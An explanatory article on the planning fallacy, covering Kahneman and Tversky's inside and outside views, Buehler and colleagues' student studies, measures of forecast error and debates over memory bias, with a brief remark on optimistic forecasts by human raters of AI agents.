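# The planning fallacy: why people underestimate costs and durations, how past outcomes correct them, and what this means for human raters of AI agents

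## What is the planning fallacy and how is it measured?

The planning fallacy is the tendency to predict that one's own project will go to plan despite knowing that similar projects have usually run late or over budget. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky introduced the term to a wide readership in 1979, in an article on errors in experts' intuitive predictions. Researchers have since looked for the fallacy in projects ranging from student theses to national railways.

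The idea appeared slightly before the article, in Kahneman and Tversky's (1977) *Intuitive Prediction*, a technical report for the US Defense Department's research agency. The report described scientists and writers who underestimate how long a project will take despite long experience of missed schedules. It cited one study of a similar bias in engineers' estimates of repair times at power stations. Kahneman and Tversky accepted that wishful thinking sometimes causes the error, but claimed, without giving data, that the error is common even when people are penalized for underestimating. Fifteen years after the article, Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, still found little psychological research on the subject.

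People show the planning fallacy when they are realistic about past projects but optimistic about the present one. Buehler and colleagues give the example of academics who carry a full briefcase home every Friday, intending to finish everything in it, though they know they have never got beyond the first job or two. In most of the optimistic biases that psychologists study, people are simply optimistic about themselves. The puzzle here is how people can hold what Buehler and colleagues call "relatively pessimistic general theories" and still be hopeful about this particular weekend. In a classroom survey by the same researchers, students reported that they had finished 68 per cent of their earlier projects later than they expected. A student who reports this and still expects to finish the next essay on schedule shows the planning fallacy, whereas one who wrongly remembers finishing past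 essays on time has a faulty memory.

A forecast can therefore be an instance of the fallacy even if the project happens to finish on time, because the mistake is disregarding the record of past projects.

### The inside view and the outside view

In *Beware the ‘inside view’*, Kahneman describes what he considers one of the most instructive experiences of his professional life. In the 1970s he convinced officials at the Israeli Ministry of Education that high schools needed a curriculum in judgment and decision making, and he assembled a team to design it and write the textbook. The team included experienced teachers, some of his psychology students and Seymour Fox, an expert in curriculum development and dean of the Hebrew University's School of Education. After about a year of Friday meetings, they had a detailed outline, a couple of chapters and a few trial lessons. Kahneman then asked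 everyone to write down privately how long it would take to submit a finished draft to the ministry. The estimates clustered around two years and ranged from one and a half to two and a half.

Kahneman then asked Fox how other teams that had built a curriculum from scratch had fared from a comparable stage. Fox, embarrassed by his own answer, said that about 40 per cent had never finished, and that those he could recall finishing had taken seven to ten years. Kahneman asked whether the present team had better skills and resources than the others, and Fox said it was slightly below average. The group debated for a few minutes and carried on as if nothing had happened. It finished the book eight years later, by which time Kahneman had left the country and the ministry had lost its enthusiasm, and nobody ever used the text. The project dates from 1976, so the article on the planning fallacy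 appeared while Kahneman's old team was still years from the end.

Fox fits the definition best because he knew how such projects turn out and still wrote down an estimate in line with everyone else's. Kahneman reports that Fox had never connected this knowledge with his own estimate until someone asked. The others did not know the odds when they wrote their estimates, so at first they were just over-optimistic. Their error came closer to the planning fallacy once they had heard Fox and continued with the project anyway.

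Kahneman and Tversky later named the two ways of answering his question. The *inside view* is forecasting from the details and plan of the case at hand. The team knew how many chapters remained and how long the first two had taken, and the cautious members probably added a few months. The *outside view* is forecasting from the recorded outcomes of similar cases, as Fox did when he thought of the other teams. Those teams formed his *reference class*, the set of completed, comparable cases whose outcomes a forecast is based on. In Kahneman's account, the forecaster starts from that record and then uses what they know about the project to adjust for whatever is special about it. His team was slightly below average, so its forecast should have been slightly worse than the already poor record.

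The 1977 report makes the same distinction, using the terms "internal" and "external" approach, and ties each approach to a kind of information. For a publisher forecasting sales of a new novel, *singular* information is about the book's author, style and plot, and *distributional* information is about how novels sell. Kahneman and Tversky argued that people rely on singular information even when it is scanty and unreliable, and that in planning this habit makes forecasts too optimistic. A building can open on time only if the materials arrive, no one strikes and the weather holds. Each disturbance is unlikely, so a planner who considers them one at a time can reasonably dismiss each. But if there are ten independent disturbances, each with a 5 per cent chance, the probability that none occurs is 0.95 to the tenth power, or about 0.60, and the plan fails about four times in ten. In their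 view, adding some slack to the schedule is rarely enough, because the padded figure stays too close to the original one.

They also noticed that the wording of a question can favour one view or the other. An expert who is asked what a new product will cost to develop breaks the total into components. If the question is instead by what percentage the cost will exceed the current budget, the expert is more likely to think of how far earlier developments overran. In *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, Kahneman and Lovallo (1993) applied the argument to business decisions, tracing over-optimistic forecasts to the inside view and to a strong tendency to treat each problem as unique.

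The curriculum story illustrates the distinction but is poor evidence that the outside view forecasts better. Kahneman acknowledges that Fox's survey was informal and that the closeness of its forecast to the eventual eight years was "surely a fluke". He favours the outside view because a well-chosen reference class shows roughly where the answer lies. Sometimes no such class exists. The 1977 report gives the example of predicting when an effective cure for leukaemia will be found, for which there is little or no distributional information. Someone who is too optimistic about such a date makes an error, but has no record of similar cases to disregard.

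### From lateness to costs, risks and benefits

In 2003 Dan Lovallo and Kahneman widened the definition in a *Harvard Business Review* article, "Delusions of Success". On their version the planning fallacy is a tendency to underestimate the time, costs and risks of a planned action and to overestimate its benefits. The change was smaller for costs than for benefits, since the 1977 report had already mentioned underestimates of cost. Much of the later literature on large projects uses the wider version. Flyvbjerg (2005), in *Policy and Planning for Large Infrastructure Projects*, for instance, describes planners who, without intending to, imagine scenarios of success and so underestimate costs and overestimate benefits. (Bent Flyvbjerg is a planning scholar who, with colleagues, assembled a large record of what such projects were supposed to cost and what they did cost.)

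The extension makes sense because a planner who works from a scenario in which everything succeeds will tend to overlook empty seats on the new railway as well as delays in building it. But the extended version is harder to test. A forecast date or cost can be compared with the actual one, whereas a 10 per cent risk of failure is compatible with either outcome, and only a run of similar forecasts can show that it is too low. It is also less clear what the forecaster knew. Most people remember some of their own late work, while a city building its first metro has no passenger numbers of its own and must look for other cities'.

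A looser definition ignores what the forecaster knew. The Project Management Institute's *Planning for the planning fallacy* applies the term to the general tendency of projects to promise too much and deliver too little. Under this definition, every late project is an example of the planning fallacy, so the term no longer explains why projects are late. For example, British Columbia joined Canada in 1871 on condition that a railway reach the west coast by 1881, and the railway was finished four years late, after an economic depression and political changes. We can't tell from the delay alone whether the people who set the date ignored the history of comparable railways, had no comparable railway to consult, had bad luck, or never believed in the date and needed it to close a deal.

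Distinguishing these possibilities matters in practice because they call for different remedies. Flyvbjerg sorts explanations of bad forecasts into technical, psychological and political-economic. Better data and models should help with technical error, and simple reality checks can temper a psychological bias. Neither will do much about *strategic misrepresentation*, in which promoters deliberately understate costs or overstate benefits to get a project approved, because the promoters may already know the true odds. The remedy in that case is to hold them accountable. In *Delusions of Success*, a comment on the 2003 article, Flyvbjerg (2013) praised the article's account of over-optimism but objected that it made too little of deliberate distortion.

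### Four measures of a forecast

One late project is weak evidence of the planning fallacy, so researchers compare many forecasts with actual outcomes. They can score the comparison in at least four ways, and these can give different results.

*Signed error* is the predicted value minus the actual value. Its average measures bias, and a negative average means systematic underestimation. *Absolute error* is the size of the miss regardless of direction, and its average measures accuracy. The *share finished on time* is the proportion of tasks done by the predicted date. The *correlation* between forecast and outcome, which runs from −1 to 1, is high when tasks with longer forecasts also take longer, even if the forecasts are far off on average.

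Suppose someone forecasts 10 days for each of five tasks, and the tasks take 9, 10, 12, 15 and 24 days. The signed errors (forecast minus actual) are +1, 0, −2, −5 and −14 days, which average −4. The absolute errors average 4.4 days. Two of the five tasks finish on time. The correlation between forecast and actual durations is undefined because the forecasts are all the same.

Adding the missing 4 days to every forecast removes the bias by bringing the mean signed error to zero, but the mean absolute error is still 4.4 days. The forecasts for the 15-day and 24-day tasks are now 4 days closer to the truth, those for the 9-day and 10-day tasks are 4 days further from it, and the 12-day task is now 2 days under its forecast instead of 2 days over. The correction doesn't make the forecaster any better at telling short tasks from long ones.

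| Forecast for the five tasks (days) | Mean signed error | Mean absolute error | Finished on time | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 for each | −4 | 4.4 | 2 of 5 | none |
| 12 for each | −2 | 4.0 | 3 of 5 | none |
| 14 for each | 0 | 4.4 | 3 of 5 | none |
| 15 for each | +1 | 4.6 | 4 of 5 | none |
| 5, 6, 8, 11 and 20 | −4 | 4.0 | 0 of 5 | 1 |

No single forecast is best on every measure. Forecasting 12 days for every task, the median outcome, gives the smallest absolute error of any uniform forecast, but it is still too short on average. Allowing 15 days would let four tasks in five finish on time, but would overestimate by a day on average. Without the task that took 24 days, the original forecasts would have been only 1.5 days short on average. A few very long delays can also produce a large mean bias in real data.

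The forecasts of 5, 6, 8, 11 and 20 days have the same bias as the uniform forecast of 10, and every task finishes late. But this forecaster knows exactly which tasks are long, so adding 4 days to each forecast makes them all correct. Real forecasts can also be informative despite their bias. The thesis students whom Buehler and colleagues followed finished about three weeks later than they predicted, on average, but their predictions correlated with the outcomes at 0.77.

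Studies differ in what they mean by "on time" and how they report cost errors. "On time" may mean by the forecaster's own date or by an external deadline, and people who regularly miss the first may meet the second. Students in the classroom survey said they finished 73 per cent of their projects on the day of the deadline. Studies of large projects usually report *cost overrun*, which is actual cost divided by forecast cost, minus one, in constant prices and from a stated baseline. Flyvbjerg's baseline is the budget at the time of the decision to build. Overrun has the opposite sign to signed error, so a bridge that was forecast to cost $100 million but cost $130 million has a signed error of −$30 million and an overrun of +30 per cent.

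The four measures can show that forecasts are too optimistic, but none of them assesses what forecasters believe about the past. To establish the planning fallacy in the strict sense, a researcher must also find out what the forecasters knew about earlier projects, usually by asking them.

### Working time and completion time

"How long will it take?" can refer to working time or completion time. Working time, which psychologists call performance time, is the time a person spends on the task itself. Completion time is the date the task is finished. Someone may correctly estimate that a report needs six hours of writing, promise it for Wednesday and deliver it the following Monday.

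Completion time includes both the time spent working and the time lost between work sessions to competing tasks, interruptions, delays and procrastination. Wiese, Buehler and Griffin (2016), in *Backward planning*, conclude from earlier research that this makes forecasts of completion time more prone to optimism than forecasts of working time. In their own experiments, they asked for the starting time, working time and finishing time separately to see where a change in the forecast came from. The curriculum team's delays came mostly from outside the working hours. Kahneman recalls divorces, illnesses and crises of coordination with bureaucracies, which slowed the writing and also produced long stretches in which almost nothing got done. People can therefore misjudge finishing dates without misjudging the effort a task needs, so a study that finds little bias in estimated hours does not contradict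 one that finds a lot of bias in estimated dates.

People who reward an AI agent for a step before its results are known are also making a forecast. If their forecasts are too optimistic, they may train the agent to take steps that look more useful than they turn out to be.

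## How far do people underestimate the time their own tasks take?

The best-known measurements come from students predicting when they would finish their own work. In the first of five studies, Buehler and colleagues telephoned 37 psychology students at the University of Waterloo in Canada who were in the last semester of an honours thesis. Each student was asked for three submission dates: a prediction as accurate as possible, a best case if everything went as well as it could, and a worst case. The course coordinator recorded when each thesis came in, so the results don't depend on the students' memories.

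The 33 students who finished before the researchers stopped keeping records had predicted that they would need 33.9 days, on average. They needed 55.5 days, which is 64 per cent longer. Even their worst-case forecasts averaged only 48.6 days, although that gap of about a week could easily be due to chance in so small a sample. Only 29.7 per cent of the students submitted by the date they had given as their best estimate, and 48.7 per cent by their worst-case date.

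Many of these students missed their forecast by no more than five or ten days, but some were extremely late, which raised the average delay to about three weeks. Hardly anyone finished well ahead of the forecast. The published averages imply that the early finishers beat their forecasts by a combined total of about 16 days, while the late ones overshot theirs by about 730.

The worst-case forecasts were less biased than the best estimates but no more accurate. Their mean absolute error was 23.2 days, compared with 22.6 for the best estimates, because the extra days improved the forecasts for late theses but made the others too long. They were also no better at distinguishing slow theses from quick ones. Their correlation with the actual times was 0.72, compared with 0.77 for the best estimates.

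With only 33 students, the study shows that they were too optimistic much more clearly than it shows by how much. The test result that Buehler and colleagues report implies a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 9 to 34 days for the average delay.

### Everyday tasks

The researchers used ordinary tasks in their second study, because an honours thesis is an unusually large job for a student and this one had no external deadline. They asked 104 psychology undergraduates to name two things they intended to finish in the coming week, one for university and one outside it. The academic tasks included essays, computer assignments and laboratory reports, and the others included fixing a bicycle, cleaning an apartment and writing to a friend. The students predicted the date and time at which they would finish each task and rated how certain they were of doing so, from 0 to 100 per cent. A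 week later they reported what they had finished, and when. Almost half of the tasks were still unfinished, so the researchers telephoned at the end of the semester to ask about those.

The students expected to finish the academic tasks in 5.8 days on average and took 10.7. For the non-academic tasks they expected 5.0 days and took 9.2, so both kinds of task took about 84 per cent longer than forecast. The students were, on average, 74.1 per cent certain of meeting their academic forecasts but met only 37.1 per cent of them, about half as many as they would have met if their certainty had been accurate. For the non-academic tasks they were 69.9 per cent certain and met 42.5 per cent. The more confident students were still somewhat more likely to finish on time.

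The certainty ratings indicate that the students believed their predictions and weren't just naming dates they hoped for. The researchers also tested whether the students named early dates to look diligent. They told some students that the main purpose of the study was to assess the accuracy of people's predictions and that they would have to report their actual finishing times a week later. They told the others only that the study was about the activities of university students. If the students were trying to make a good impression, those who knew their predictions would be checked should have been more realistic, but they were just as optimistic as the others.

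This is good evidence against the idea that students were bluffing and would stop once they expected a check, but weaker evidence against self-presentation in general. With about a hundred students, the test could have missed a modest difference. Neither group forecast anonymously, so students in both may have wanted to seem capable. A commenter on the discussion forum LessWrong, in a thread titled *planning fallacy*, quotes a Wikipedia passage about an experiment in which people who made predictions anonymously showed no optimistic bias. This summary is second-hand and gives no figures, and it can't outweigh the second study's result, but it does cover anonymous forecasts, which that study didn't test.

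Students' deadlines predicted when they would finish better than their own forecasts did. Sixty-two students had an external deadline for their academic task, on average 12.9 days away. They expected to finish in 5.9 days on average but reported finishing in 11.0, so 80.6 per cent met the deadline and only 38.7 per cent met their own forecast. A guess that everyone would finish two days before the deadline would have been almost exactly right on average. Finishing times correlated with deadlines at 0.82, whereas students' forecasts for academic tasks correlated with the outcomes at only 0.36. The forecasts were also only weakly related to the deadlines, with a correlation of 0.23.

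However, people do not always ignore deadlines when they forecast. These students reported their deadlines only at the second session. In the third study, the researchers asked for the deadline before the forecast. The forecasts followed the deadlines closely (a correlation of 0.87) and fell short by only about a day (6.0 days predicted, 7.1 actual). The two studies differed in other ways, but some of the large error in the second study may have come from students who did not have the due date in mind. Deadlines can also influence people too much when they forecast somebody else's work. In *More time, more work*, Goswami and Urminsky (2020) found that longer time limits led to longer forecasts even when the forecaster knew that the limit was arbitrary and that the person doing the task was unaware of it.

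### When people overestimate instead

People tend to be optimistic about finishing dates, but not in every kind of time estimate. *From Origami to Software Development* (Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen, 2012) reviewed research from psychology on how long people think tasks will take, and research from engineering and management on estimates of effort. Their later book, *Time Predictions* (2018), reports no general tendency towards optimism or pessimism across all the tasks and projects in the literature. In laboratory studies of everyday tasks, the average forecast was about right. People tend to be pessimistic when an optimistic forecast would have bad consequences for them, for instance when customers will be angry if their food comes late.

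This conflicts less with the Waterloo results than it seems to. The 2012 review covers working time, which people are less prone to underestimate than finishing dates. Laboratory tasks also leave out much of what delays work elsewhere, since participants start straight away and meet few unexpected obstacles. *Self-regulation of time* (2022), an article on students' time estimates, notes that researchers still disagree about whether people usually underestimate or overestimate. It adds that researchers have tended to study long tasks in natural settings and short ones in experiments. Simply comparing the two sets of studies therefore can't separate the effect of a task's length from the effect of its setting.

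In laboratory studies, a task's length seems to affect whether people overestimate or underestimate it. In one set of experiments, participants tended to overestimate tasks of up to four or five minutes and underestimate tasks of eight to sixteen minutes. But Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen warn that much of the apparent evidence on length comes from the way researchers sort the tasks. For example, several equally experienced workers might each forecast 100 hours for the same job. Some have bad luck and take 120 hours, and others have good luck and take 80. A researcher who measures the size of a job by the hours it took will conclude that large jobs overrun and small ones finish early, although every worker had the same job. Measuring size by the forecast creates the opposite illusion, because forecasts that happen to be high tend to be overestimates.

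Findings on whether people underestimate larger tasks more vary with how studies measure task size. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen compared 13 studies of task size and forecasting error. All seven that measured size by actual time or cost found that people underestimated larger tasks more. The studies that measured it by forecast time or budget found little or no underestimation of larger tasks.

Experimenters can avoid the problem by setting the size of the task in advance. In one experiment, participants forecast how long they would need to count the sheets in stacks of paper, and were more optimistic about the larger stacks. Other controlled experiments have had similar results, so the effect of length is probably real, at least for small tasks.

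But people don't switch from overestimating to underestimating at a fixed duration. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen describe an experiment in which people watched a circle on a screen for between 494 and 847 milliseconds, then tried to reproduce the interval by pressing a key. Their reproductions of the longest intervals were too short. A week later, when the intervals ran from 847 to 1,200 milliseconds, the same people's reproductions of the 847-millisecond interval were too long. Their judgments drifted towards the middle of the range used in each session. This is a reasonable habit for an uncertain forecaster, because a forecast near the middle of the range for similar tasks is less likely to be wildly wrong, even though it will be too low for the long tasks and too high for the short ones.

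A short task can still overrun badly if it is complicated. In a study of teams building Lego models, pairs forecast 23 minutes of combined work and spent 36. Teams of four forecast 30 minutes of combined work and spent 53. The larger teams had allowed some extra time for coordinating four people, but far too little.

The effect of experience is less clear. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen find that forecasters make the largest errors in unfamiliar situations. Roy (2014), in *Belief in optimism might be more problematic than actual optimism*, reports that people with more experience of a task are often more inclined to underestimate how long it will take. Both can be true, because practice may make forecasts more accurate while most remain too low. Experience seems to help most when people regularly find out how long they took. Roy cites research in which people estimated durations accurately if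 they often received this feedback, as experienced swimmers do, and inaccurately if they did not.

The wording of the question also affects the size of the error, sometimes dramatically. Forecasters become more optimistic when they have to say how much they can do in a given time, especially if the time is short and the list is long. In an early experiment, people with twelve possible errands and two hours to spare thought they could complete a set that would have taken about five hours. The unit matters too. When Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen asked 74 software professionals to estimate a small programming task, those who answered in work hours estimated 45 hours, while those who answered in workdays estimated the equivalent of 88. A researcher could therefore have found either an overrun or an underrun for the same task and the same kind of forecaster, depending on the unit.

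### Professional software estimates

Software development has produced many of the professional estimates that researchers have compared with outcomes. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen found no general bias towards optimism in software estimates, despite the field's reputation for missed schedules. Most of the data came from small tasks, for which the developers' estimates were unbiased or somewhat too high. Among projects of at least 100 work hours, however, the median overrun was about 20 per cent. Some of those projects probably overran by much more, because a task can take six hours longer than a two-hour estimate but not six hours less.

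An overrun of 20 per cent is small compared with the students' delays, but it measures hours of work, whereas the delays measure calendar time. A project that needs 20 per cent more hours than planned can easily finish more than 20 per cent late if the developers have other work. The main figures are below.

| Task | What people forecast | Forecast | Actual | Longer than forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
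| Honours theses, best estimate | finishing date | 33.9 days | 55.5 days | 64% |
| Honours theses, worst case | finishing date | 48.6 days | 55.5 days | 14% |
| Academic tasks for the coming week | finishing date | 5.8 days | 10.7 days | 84% |
| Other tasks for the coming week | finishing date | 5.0 days | 9.2 days | 84% |
| Lego models, teams of two | working time | 23 minutes | 36 minutes | about 55% |
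| Lego models, teams of four | working time | 30 minutes | 53 minutes | about 75% |
| Software projects of 100 hours or more | working time | varies | varies | about 20% (median) |

In the studies that report accuracy, forecasts were too high or too low by an average of 20 to 30 per cent. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen consider most professions fairly accurate by this measure, despite the stories of extreme overruns. An error of that size is respectable for an innovative construction project but poor for a daily walk to the bus stop.

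They also suggest why overruns may be more common in ordinary life than in experiments, even if people are no more optimistic. Someone who correctly foresees how long it will take to sand, prime and paint the kitchen cupboards may decide not to start, so optimistic forecasts are overrepresented among the projects that people do begin. In an experiment, everybody does the task, whatever they expected. On this account, a collection of late projects can exaggerate how optimistic people are in general, although the people doing those projects still finish late.

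### How reliable are the student figures?

As of October 2026, there seems to be no direct replication of either of the first two studies and no meta-analysis of forecast finishing dates. Support for their findings comes from later studies with different tasks and procedures. Wiese and colleagues list six papers published after 1994 that found the same underestimation in personal, academic and work-related tasks. Only one of the six papers was by members of the original group.

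*Using Our Past to Predict Our Future* (Friesdorf, 2020), a doctoral dissertation that Buehler supervised, is one of the larger recent projects, with six studies and 1,747 participants. In the first two studies, 322 people reported how early or late they had finished earlier projects compared with their predictions. On average they said they had been slightly late, but this awareness did not make their next forecast less optimistic. That fits the definition of the planning fallacy, although some may have remembered their record as better than it was.

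At least one finding in this area has failed to replicate, though it concerned a remedy. Sanna and Schwarz reported in 2004 that students overcame the planning fallacy by listing reasons why they might do badly in a coming exam. Munnich, Ortega and colleagues could not reproduce this, as they reported in a 2018 conference poster, *Reducing the Overconfidence Effect and Planning Fallacy*. The failed replication is little evidence of whether students underestimate in the first place.

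The effect of the narrow samples is harder to assess. Psychology students can miss a private forecast with little consequence, which probably makes their errors larger than those of a professional with a customer waiting. But an essay is shorter and more familiar than most professional projects, and the evidence on task length suggests that people underestimate larger jobs by more. These two studies alone don't show which influence is stronger.

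The second study probably overstates how much students underestimate, because it had them choose tasks that they intended to finish within a week. An essay that would really take eleven days qualified only if the student wrongly expected to finish it within the week, so the rule favoured tasks about which students were already too optimistic. The thesis study did not select its tasks in this way, and its percentage error was smaller, but the two kinds of work are too different for the comparison to confirm that the rule inflated the second study's result.

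Self-reported finishing times probably bias the results in the opposite direction, making forecasts look better than they were. They affect only the second study, where a student who said "Wednesday" at one session may prefer to remember finishing on Wednesday at the next. Memory errors in the calls at the end of the semester could go either way. Self-reports are a bigger problem in research on working time. In *Time-on-task estimation for tasks lasting hours spread over multiple days* (2025), students in an introductory programming course overestimated how long they had worked on their assignments 79 per cent of the time, usually by 45 per cent or more, although they thought they could remember accurately. Compared with those reports, even a perfect forecast would usually have looked too low.

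Leaving out unfinished tasks also makes the average delays look smaller than they were. Four thesis students had not submitted two semesters after the survey, and the researchers excluded them from the averages. If each had taken 200 days, the average for all 37 would have been about 71 days instead of 55.5. In the second study, the averages exclude 6 academic and 16 non-academic tasks that were unfinished when the researchers telephoned at the end of the semester. The percentages of tasks finished on time don't have this problem, because Buehler and colleagues counted unfinished tasks as having missed their forecasts.

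## Why do people underestimate?

Most of the students in these studies knew that they tended to finish late but still forecast early dates. Psychologists disagree about why. People may plan a task without thinking about earlier ones, or think about earlier ones and decide that they don't apply. They may remember those tasks as shorter than they were, or believe in an early date because they want one. Some underestimation may come from how plans add up durations rather than from psychology. Tasks can run late by much more than they can finish early, and a sum of typical durations doesn't allow for this.

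### Planning without looking back

Kahneman and Tversky thought that people base their forecasts on a plan and neglect how their past projects went. In their third study, Buehler and colleagues tried to observe this as it happened. They left each of 78 students alone with a tape recorder and a questionnaire about a school project they planned to finish in the next two weeks. The students gave the deadline, forecast when they would finish, and said aloud every thought that came to mind. A research assistant who did not know the hypotheses sorted the thoughts into seven categories.

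Among the 67 students whose recordings were audible, an average of 71 per cent of a student's thoughts were plans, such as starting on Tuesday and finishing on Wednesday, and only 3 per cent concerned possible problems. Another 7 per cent concerned past experience, mostly projects that had gone well. Memories of past problems made up about 1 per cent. On average, the students were 83.5 per cent certain that they would meet their forecasts, but 43.6 per cent of them did.

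But a record of people's thoughts can miss things that influence their forecasts. In the fourth study, students with two weeks to do an assignment forecast that they would finish in 7.9 days, and students with one week forecast 3.9 days. Yet only 4.1 per cent of them mentioned the deadline when they wrote down their thoughts. Past experience could also have influenced the forecasts without being mentioned. Buehler and colleagues suggest that the students saw no need to mention a deadline the experimenter already knew about, but this would not explain why they also left out their past experience.

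The fourth study gives stronger evidence because the researchers changed what the students thought about. They gave 123 students a computer tutorial that took about an hour, with a deadline of one or two weeks, and the computer logged when each student finished. A control group only forecast when they would finish. A second group first recalled how close to the deadline they had finished similar assignments, and was told to keep this in mind. A third group recalled the same things, then worked out when they would finish the tutorial if they behaved as usual and described a plausible way this could happen, based on their past experience.

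| | Control | Recalled the past | Linked it to the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast (days) | 5.5 | 5.3 | 7.0 |
| Actual (days) | 6.8 | 6.3 | 7.0 |
| Mean absolute error (days) | 1.8 | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| Finished by the forecast time | 29% | 38% | 60% |
| Correlation of forecast and actual | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.75 |

Recalling the past made no detectable difference to the forecasts. The students in the second group had just reported that they usually finished about a day before the deadline, but they still forecast much earlier dates. This counts against the simplest version of the explanation, that people would forecast sensibly if reminded of their record.

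Linking the past to the task removed the average bias. The forecasts were no more accurate, though, and the typical miss stayed at nearly two days. The correlation was somewhat higher in this group, but not significantly. The effect on the forecasts is also less certain than the averages suggest, because it only just reached statistical significance, with about 40 students in each group.

It is not clear why the linking worked. The students don't seem to have copied their usual behaviour into the forecast, since their usual finishing times did not correlate significantly with their forecasts in any group. Copying it would have replaced an optimistic error of about a day with a pessimistic one of more than two days. Deadlines averaged about ten and a half days, and these students said they typically finished 1.3 days early, so they would have forecast about nine days. They actually finished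 in under seven.

The exercise may have made the students more cautious in general. It may also have worked only because they had to imagine a slow version of the task, whether or not it came from their past. Buehler and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule this out, because no group imagined a slow version without reference to the past. The thesis students' worst-case forecasts had a similar effect, although nobody told those students to think about earlier projects.

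### Explaining lateness away

People who remember being late may decide that the delay is irrelevant to the present task. Buehler and colleagues imagine an academic who blames a visit from the in-laws for not finishing a briefcase of work. The in-laws are away this weekend, so the academic expects to finish everything. Each such explanation may be true, but if something different goes wrong every weekend, the academic should expect another interruption, even without knowing what it will be.

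In the third study, students explained one occasion when they had missed their own forecast and one when a friend had missed theirs. On seven-point scales, assistants rated the students' reasons for their own lateness as more temporary than their reasons for a friend's (4.7 against 3.8) and more specific to the project (4.2 against 3.6). The students also tended to blame outside circumstances more for their own lateness, but this difference could have been due to chance.

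In the fourth study, the students explained why they had or hadn't finished the tutorial by their forecast time, and rated their own explanations. Those who finished late rated the cause as more temporary (4.5 against 3.0) and more specific to that type of assignment (4.2 against 3.1) than those who finished on time did. They were not significantly more likely to blame other people or circumstances. The late students therefore tended to believe that the cause would not recur, and they could believe this even when the cause was their own laziness.

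This explanation fits well with the failure of simple recall to correct forecasts, because someone who regards each late project as an exception can describe all of them accurately and leave the next forecast unchanged. In an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology (SPSP), Buehler still cites the feeling that earlier experiences aren't relevant as one reason people overlook them.

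But neither study shows that these explanations affect forecasts. The students gave their explanations after making their forecasts, and in the fourth study after finishing the task. Selection could also have produced the differences. In the third study the students chose which late project to describe, and may have picked one that really was exceptional. In the fourth, people with predictable lives may have been more likely to finish on time, and would have been right to give stable reasons. A better test would change how people explain a past delay and then measure whether their next forecast changes.

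### Misremembered durations

People may forecast badly even when they consult the past, because they remember it wrongly. Someone who took 40 minutes to do a job but remembers taking 30 will forecast 30 without being optimistic. Roy, Christenfeld and McKenzie defended this explanation in *The broad applicability of memory bias* (2005), having proposed it in an earlier article. Roy later suggested that people start with a rough idea of how long a kind of task usually takes and adjust it for the case at hand. If that starting figure is too short, the forecast will tend to be too short as well.

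On this account, people should misjudge the durations of past and future tasks in the same way. *Bias in memory predicts bias in estimation of future task duration* (Roy and Christenfeld, 2007) found similar bias in both, and experience with a task and the delay before estimating affected both in the same way. People did not underestimate tasks that were new to them. Neglect of the past does not easily explain this last result, because people with no experience of a task can still plan it too optimistically. *Effect of task length on remembered and predicted duration* (Roy and Christenfeld, 2008) used tasks lasting between 1 and 15 minutes. People tended to overestimate tasks of less than two minutes and underestimate longer ones, whether they were remembering or predicting.

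Dale Griffin and Roger Buehler, who co-wrote the student studies, replied in 2005 that the comparison between the theories was unfair, because their own theory made no prediction in many of the areas where the memory account seemed to predict results better. Roy and colleagues answered that they had never claimed that only one theory was right. They thought that underestimation almost certainly has several causes, but that ignoring one's memories can't be a complete explanation if those memories are wrong.

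Memory errors can't be the whole explanation either, because the people who most clearly show the planning fallacy remember being late. The students in the fourth study did not remember finishing their assignments implausibly early. The two sides are partly talking about different memories, since a student can forget how many hours an essay took but remember handing it in on the last evening. Faulty memory therefore explains errors in working time better than errors in completion dates.

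If memory is at fault, telling people how long they really took should improve their forecasts. *Correcting Memory Improves Accuracy of Predicted Task Duration* (Roy, Mitten and Christenfeld, 2008) found that giving people correct durations helped in all three experiments. In two of them, students learned how long they had taken on a similar earlier task before they forecast a paper-counting or essay-writing task. In the other, people in places such as fast food restaurants and video arcades learned how long the task took others on average. This suggests that a correct figure can help even if it comes from other people's experience.

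Thomas and König (2018), in *Knowledge of Previous Tasks*, got a different result. In their third experiment, 80 students either corrected the formatting and errors in an essay or built a Lego castle. A week later, all of them predicted how long correcting the essay would take and then did it, some for the second time. Half of each group had learned exactly how long their first task took.

| First task | Told how long it took? | Forecast for the essay (minutes) | Actual (minutes) |
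|---|---|---|---|
| Same essay | no | 25.0 | 24.1 |
| Same essay | yes | 22.2 | 21.3 |
| Lego castle | no | 23.1 | 32.2 |
| Lego castle | yes | 25.5 | 30.6 |

Having done the same essay before removed the bias, and knowing how long the first task took made no significant difference. Thomas and König suggest that people learn from the experience itself, because they realize when they finish that they misjudged the job and use that in their next estimate.

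The students who had done the essay before did not forecast longer times than those who had built the castle, averaging 23.6 minutes compared with 24.3. They met their forecast because they worked faster, taking 22.7 minutes while the castle group took 31.4. They had learned something about forecasting, since their average forecast had risen from 19.5 minutes the week before. But if the essay had again taken them 28.6 minutes, as it did the first time, their forecast would still have been about five minutes too short. Practice on an identical task can therefore make someone's forecasts look accurate largely by speeding up the work.

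The absence of a feedback effect is also weaker evidence against the memory account than it seems. Students who repeated the essay without feedback were already nearly right on average, so feedback had almost no bias to remove. Among students who repeated the essay, the errors had a standard deviation of 3.6 minutes with feedback and 6.7 without. Since the average error was close to zero in both groups, this suggests that feedback made individual forecasts more accurate. Thomas and König's test compared average bias, so it could not detect such an improvement. Feedback did not reduce the spread of errors among students who had built the castle, which is to be expected because it was about a different task.

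Their first experiment showed that knowing how long a different task took can mislead. All 40 students learned how long their first task had taken. Those who had built a toy castle in about 19 minutes forecast about 20 for the essay, which took them 38. Those who had done the essay in about 34 minutes forecast 33 and took 30. In both groups the average forecast was close to the time the students had just learned, as if they had started from that figure and adjusted it too little. Psychologists call this *anchoring*. It can produce underestimates or overestimates, depending on whether the earlier task was shorter or longer.

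These experiments also suggest that people do not always neglect the past. When Thomas and König asked the students in the third experiment what they had based their second forecast on, 85 per cent of those who had done the essay before and 60 per cent of those who had built the castle cited the first task. That task was an obvious comparison because they had done it in the same laboratory only a week earlier. A student planning a term paper, by contrast, has to decide which of many earlier assignments is similar enough to compare.

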